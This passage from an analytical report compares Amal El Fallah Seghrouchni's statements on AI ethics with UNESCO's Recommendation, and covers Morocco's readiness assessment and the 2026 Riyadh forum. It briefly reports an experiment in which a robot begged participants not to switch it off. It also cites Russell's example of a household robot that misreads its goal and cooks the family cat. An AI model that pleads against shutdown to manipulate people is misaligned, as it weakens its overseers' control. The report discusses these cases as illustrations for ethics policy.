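- **Gender.** Women made up about 42% of engineering graduates in 2018, one of the highest shares in the world. They still lagged behind men in internet use, and there was no overall policy to close the digital gap.
- **Culture and environment.** Morocco had no policy for using AI to preserve its heritage or indigenous languages, and none to limit the environmental effects of AI.
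- **Research.** The number of scientific publications on AI rose from 89 in 2012 to 1,123 in 2022, but research and development spending did not exceed 0.75% of GDP. Training in ethics was lacking.
- **Work.** A government forecast from 2020 put 34.8% of Moroccan jobs at high risk of automation within about fifteen years.

UNESCO nevertheless judged the environment favourable for a national AI policy. That was generous for a country that ranked 88th of 193 in the 2023 government AI readiness index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, behind Egypt and Tunisia. The ministry responsible for digital policy helped organise the workshops and collect the information, which gave the government a stake in the findings but also made the assessment less independent. The report ends with 17 recommendations, including that Morocco revise its laws, involve several sectors and disciplines in governing AI,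 and retrain workers whose jobs are at risk.

This kind of assessment is useful to a government that wants to apply the Recommendation but does not know where to begin. It is much less useful against an unwilling government, because it surveys laws, skills and infrastructure and would not reveal how the police use their cameras.

### The Riyadh forum of September 2026

UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI took place in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), an announcement by IRCAI, a research centre that helped organise a workshop there, presented the Recommendation's fifth anniversary as a chance to review how countries had applied it. About 1,200 people attended, according to *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

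Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, told the opening session that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI. Abdullah Alghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, argued for common principles that each country would adapt to its own priorities and culture. He said Saudi Arabia had introduced a data protection law in 2021, ethical principles in line with the Recommendation in 2022, and a national framework for managing AI risks in 2026. The data protection law came in the same year as the Recommendation, so it is weak evidence of the Recommendation's influence.

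More than 60 ministers and other representatives attended the forum. A closed ministerial meeting there led to a joint statement by Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, an international centre for AI research and ethics. Alghamdi co-chaired the meeting with Regnér and also chairs ICAIRE's board, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026), so the same official led two of the three parties to the statement.

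The statement called on countries to keep building on the Recommendation, and asked UNESCO to give them more help with national strategies. It also asked for particular attention to developing countries, especially in Africa, and to unequal access to AI infrastructure. The fullest account found, allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), mentions no deadlines, new duties for states, mass surveillance or social scoring.

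## What El Fallah Seghrouchni has said about the Recommendation and AI ethics

### The interview of June 2021

On 21 June 2021, as the special committee began its second session, the French telecommunications consultancy Sofrecom published an interview with El Fallah Seghrouchni, taken from a white paper on data and AI. The timing was probably a coincidence. The latest event she mentions in Sofrecom's *Ethics* (2021) is a European Parliament report of 20 January, so she may have answered the questions months earlier.

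She mentions UNESCO's draft when the interviewer asks about her role in COMEST. She says the commission is working on the ethics of connected devices, land use and "other critical topics", and that UNESCO had released "a report of the work on AI ethics" the previous August and was discussing it with its member states. She doesn't say that she or COMEST had commented on it. This makes it a little less likely that COMEST was reviewing the draft when she spoke, though the "other critical topics" could have included it.

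Her date is slightly off, because the AHEG's first draft is dated 7 September 2020. That draft is marked as a second revision, so an earlier version may have existed, but the experts only began their revision meeting on 31 August. She probably remembered the date only roughly. None of the sources found contains her own account of the drafting, and this short answer is the closest to one.

She has said much more about AI ethics in general than about the Recommendation. She thinks AI causes more distrust than other new sciences because it affects people "in their most intimate aspects" by recognising faces, arguing with users, stirring emotions and possibly keeping personal data forever. She accepts that efficiency and ethics often conflict, but doesn't think faster innovation justifies ignoring the risks. The safeguards she proposes are mostly about personal data. Companies should collect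 only what they need and keep it for a limited time, and people should be able to withdraw their consent and have their data corrected or erased. She also wants technologies adapted to users' "technological IQ", since people cannot freely consent to something they don't understand.

The Recommendation includes informed consent and erasure but does not spell out a right to withdraw consent. El Fallah Seghrouchni wants to eradicate every kind of bias, whereas in paragraph 29 the states called for "all reasonable efforts" to minimise it. Minimising bias is the more realistic aim for systems that learn from human records.

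In April 2020, a few weeks after joining COMEST, El Fallah Seghrouchni told the news agency MAP that science and technology are not "neutral" and need an ethical and legal framework, according to *Moroccan Scientist Touts Artificial Intelligence to Fight COVID-19* (Dardar, 2020). She also wanted developing countries, especially in Africa, to draw on local values and knowledge when they bring AI into their development policies. This is the only statement found from before the AHEG's first version of May 2020, and it is too general to connect with any passage of the text.

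Most of that interview was about the pandemic. She recommended automatic monitoring of patients and mentioned drones in India that checked whether people were taking precautions. Dardar records no reservation from her about the drones, though the later sentence against mass surveillance might well cover that use.

### The slides on AI and human rights

El Fallah Seghrouchni set out her concerns more systematically in the slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, posted on the website of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The slides are undated, but she signs them as a member of COMEST and head of Ai movement, so she probably gave the talk between late 2021 and 2023.

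One slide lists initiatives on AI ethics. She writes that UNESCO held a global consultation on "its ethics project" in summer 2020 and proposed "the first recommendations" in November 2022. The list also includes work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by the European Parliament. She claims no part in any of these initiatives. The November 2022 date is a year too late. Most of the list repeats her answers to Sofrecom, but the wrong date is in the part she added later, so it looks like a slip made while updating old material. Another slide dates a remark by the mathematician Norbert Wiener to 1942, although he published it in 1960. The mistake about UNESCO is therefore poor evidence of how closely she followed the negotiations.

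She names six concerns in her slides, and the Recommendation covers most of them at least in part. This does not show that she influenced the text, because the slides came after the drafts, and privacy, bias and human autonomy were already standard subjects in AI ethics when the AHEG began its work.

**Algorithmic subordination** is her term for people handing authority to a machine that then decides on their behalf. Her examples include a system that affects which field school leavers can study, one that grants loans, a drone that decides to launch a missile, and a car that will not start until the driver buckles up. Under paragraph 14 of the Recommendation, AI should not subordinate anyone, and paragraphs 26, 35 and 36 keep responsibility and some final decisions with people. The drone would conflict with the passages on life-and-death decisions. The seat-belt lock would probably be acceptable,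 because the Recommendation allows people to cede control in limited contexts.

El Fallah Seghrouchni is more interested in who governs an AI system than the states were, who mainly wanted to make sure that someone answers for what it does. She puts the share of the world's population who can code or build algorithms at less than 0.05%. That would be about four million people, which seems much too low if it includes everyone who can program, but her concern does not depend on the exact number. The states came closest to addressing that concern in paragraphs 44 and 47, on public literacy and on giving affected groups a part in governance.

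Of her concerns, the one about **manipulation and nudges** matches the Recommendation most closely. A nudge is an indirect suggestion that steers people's choices without forcing them. She cites an experiment in Germany in which a robot begged people not to switch it off, and 13 of the 43 participants left it on. On the same slide she calls empathic robots that look like children "irresistible", although the other 30 participants switched this one off. Paragraph 125 calls for guidelines on human-robot interaction, with special attention to the use of AI to exploit people's cognitive biases. Paragraph 127 adds that users should be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine and to refuse the interaction.

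She also mentions nudging by governments, citing Barack Obama and David Cameron as politicians who used it to fight obesity or promote recycling. The Recommendation does not address this directly. Paragraph 44 refers only to protection from "undue influence", a term a government is unlikely to apply to its own recycling campaign.

Her example on privacy is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. She argues that the more data algorithms have, the more they learn and the better they manipulate. For her, privacy is thus largely a defence against manipulation. Paragraph 32 similarly ties privacy to human autonomy, but paragraphs 33–34 and 72–74 are mostly about legal grounds, impact assessments and security. Paragraph 73 mentions micro-targeted advertising, but as a commercial use of data, so her political example fits it badly.

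She divides **bias** into three kinds:

- **Cognitive bias.** Software associates "woman" with words such as "nanny" and "receptionist", and "man" with "philosopher" and "captain".
- **Economic bias.** In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own products in shopping results.
- **Statistical bias.** Amazon's tool for selecting job candidates learned from unbalanced data on men and women.

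Paragraphs 29, 66 and 90 cover stereotypes and discriminatory results, including those that come from training data. The Google case fits better under paragraph 120, on abuse of a dominant market position. The states treated such abuse as a question of competition, but she groups the Google case with sexist word associations because in both the user receives a slanted result without knowing it.

The same slide has "language inclusion" in its title but no example of it. She gave one on a panel in Riyadh in December 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Exploring Transparency and Explainability in AI* (2024), she said that Africa has around 800 dialects and that nobody can ask all their speakers to use English. Some of the languages her ministry worked on lacked the basic digital building blocks that a language model needs. She wants people to be able to use AI in the language they already speak,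 which paragraph 28 supports in more general terms. Paragraphs 94 and 95 are more about preserving languages that might disappear partly because of AI.

She goes further on cognitive rights than the states did in the Recommendation. Her example is a constitutional amendment presented in the Chilean Congress in October 2020, which would protect "mental identity" from manipulation. The states recognised in the Recommendation's preamble that AI affects the human mind, and under paragraph 126 they should consider the ethics of brain-computer interfaces, but they did not create a right to mental identity. Such a right would have been unlikely to win agreement in 2021, when some states would not accept even a right to know about algorithmic decisions.

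Her last concern is **value alignment**, which means making sure that a machine pursues the goal its users actually have. She borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which parents tell a household robot to make their child's dinner if they come home late. One evening the housekeeper has forgotten to cook, the hungry child demands to eat, and the robot could follow its instruction only by cooking the cat.

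None of the values, principles or policy areas in the Recommendation deals with this problem by name. Paragraph 26 requires a legitimate aim and a suitable method. Feeding a child is a legitimate aim, but the parents left out something too obvious to mention. Paragraph 27, on preventing unwanted harm, would cover the result, and testing under paragraph 51 might reveal the fault beforehand. Even so, the states wrote mainly about people who choose bad aims or careless methods, and said little about machines that misinterpret a good aim.

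### Interviews and speeches from 2023 to 2026

An April 2023 profile in the Moroccan outlet Medias24 presented her commitment to ethics, inclusion and social justice, according to a summary by Ai movement. She discussed the Recommendation itself in Industries.ma's *Interview with Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni* in 2024, two months before she became minister. She called it one of the most ambitious frameworks in the field, noted that 193 states had adopted it, and said that Morocco followed it through its partnerships with UNESCO. This was a generous description of Morocco's position, since UNESCO had just found that the country had no law specifically on AI.

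She also argued for rules on commercial grounds, saying Morocco had to meet international standards to export its products. Under paragraph 120 of the Recommendation, developers from countries with ethical standards should keep to them when they export to countries without any.

On 16 December 2024, by then a minister, she addressed the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, in Riyadh. She said that Morocco was among the first countries to announce that it was implementing the Recommendation, according to the transcript in IGF's *Exploring Transparency and Explainability in AI* (2024). She cited only the favourable findings of UNESCO's readiness assessment. She listed personal data protection among Morocco's strengths, though UNESCO had found that the country's data protection law needed updating.

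The speech is good evidence of how she sees her own role. She said she had been executive president of Ai movement and had signed the Manhattan Declaration, a statement on the scientific understanding of AI, with 21 other researchers that September. She did not claim any part in drafting the Recommendation, though this would have been at least as relevant to her audience, which included a senior UNESCO official. She did not mention COMEST either, so she was evidently not listing everything.

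In February 2025 El Fallah Seghrouchni met Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who had assisted the states during the negotiations. They discussed cooperation on AI, and Ramos praised Morocco's contribution to UNESCO's initiatives, according to MAP (2025). The agency's short report does not mention the Recommendation. In July 2026 El Fallah Seghrouchni attended the opening of the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Gouvernance de l'IA* (2026).

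Her most detailed remarks on a principle of the Recommendation come from the Riyadh panel, held the same day as her speech. She said that transparency concerns how a system functions and whether it meets expectations, while explainability means justifying a particular decision. If software scores people in a court or a hospital, she said, someone must be able to justify the score from the system's technical parameters. This is close to what paragraph 38 recommends.

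Digital Watch records that later in the discussion she explained why this is so hard. Large language models have up to billions of parameters and keep changing as they learn, so no human can follow what happens inside them. She said people get lost when they have to consider more than about three correlations at once. If, as she argued, courts and hospitals must justify every score and nobody can explain the largest models, those models should not produce the scores. She did not draw this conclusion, and the states did not go quite that far, although paragraph 37 recognises that a lack of transparency can limit where a system may legally be used.

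Her own remedy was smaller, cleaner datasets. A system for agriculture does not need data on mining, and using less data would also help the climate. Paragraph 86 likewise favours methods that save data and energy. She also argued that ChatGPT had stopped work on the European Union's AI Act and that a new version in 2025 was uncertain, but the Act had been in force since August 2024. The states shared her broader view that technology changes faster than law, and paragraph 69 encourages them to review their rules regularly.

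By May 2026, according to H24info's *L'IA peut simplifier la relation Etat-citoyen* (2026), she was presenting AI as a tool the state could use to make public administration more efficient, simplify its relations with citizens, and strengthen transparency. In the Recommendation, transparency is mainly something governments and companies owe the people affected by their AI systems. A ministry could use AI to publish its records faster but still be unable to explain to an applicant why an algorithm rejected her.
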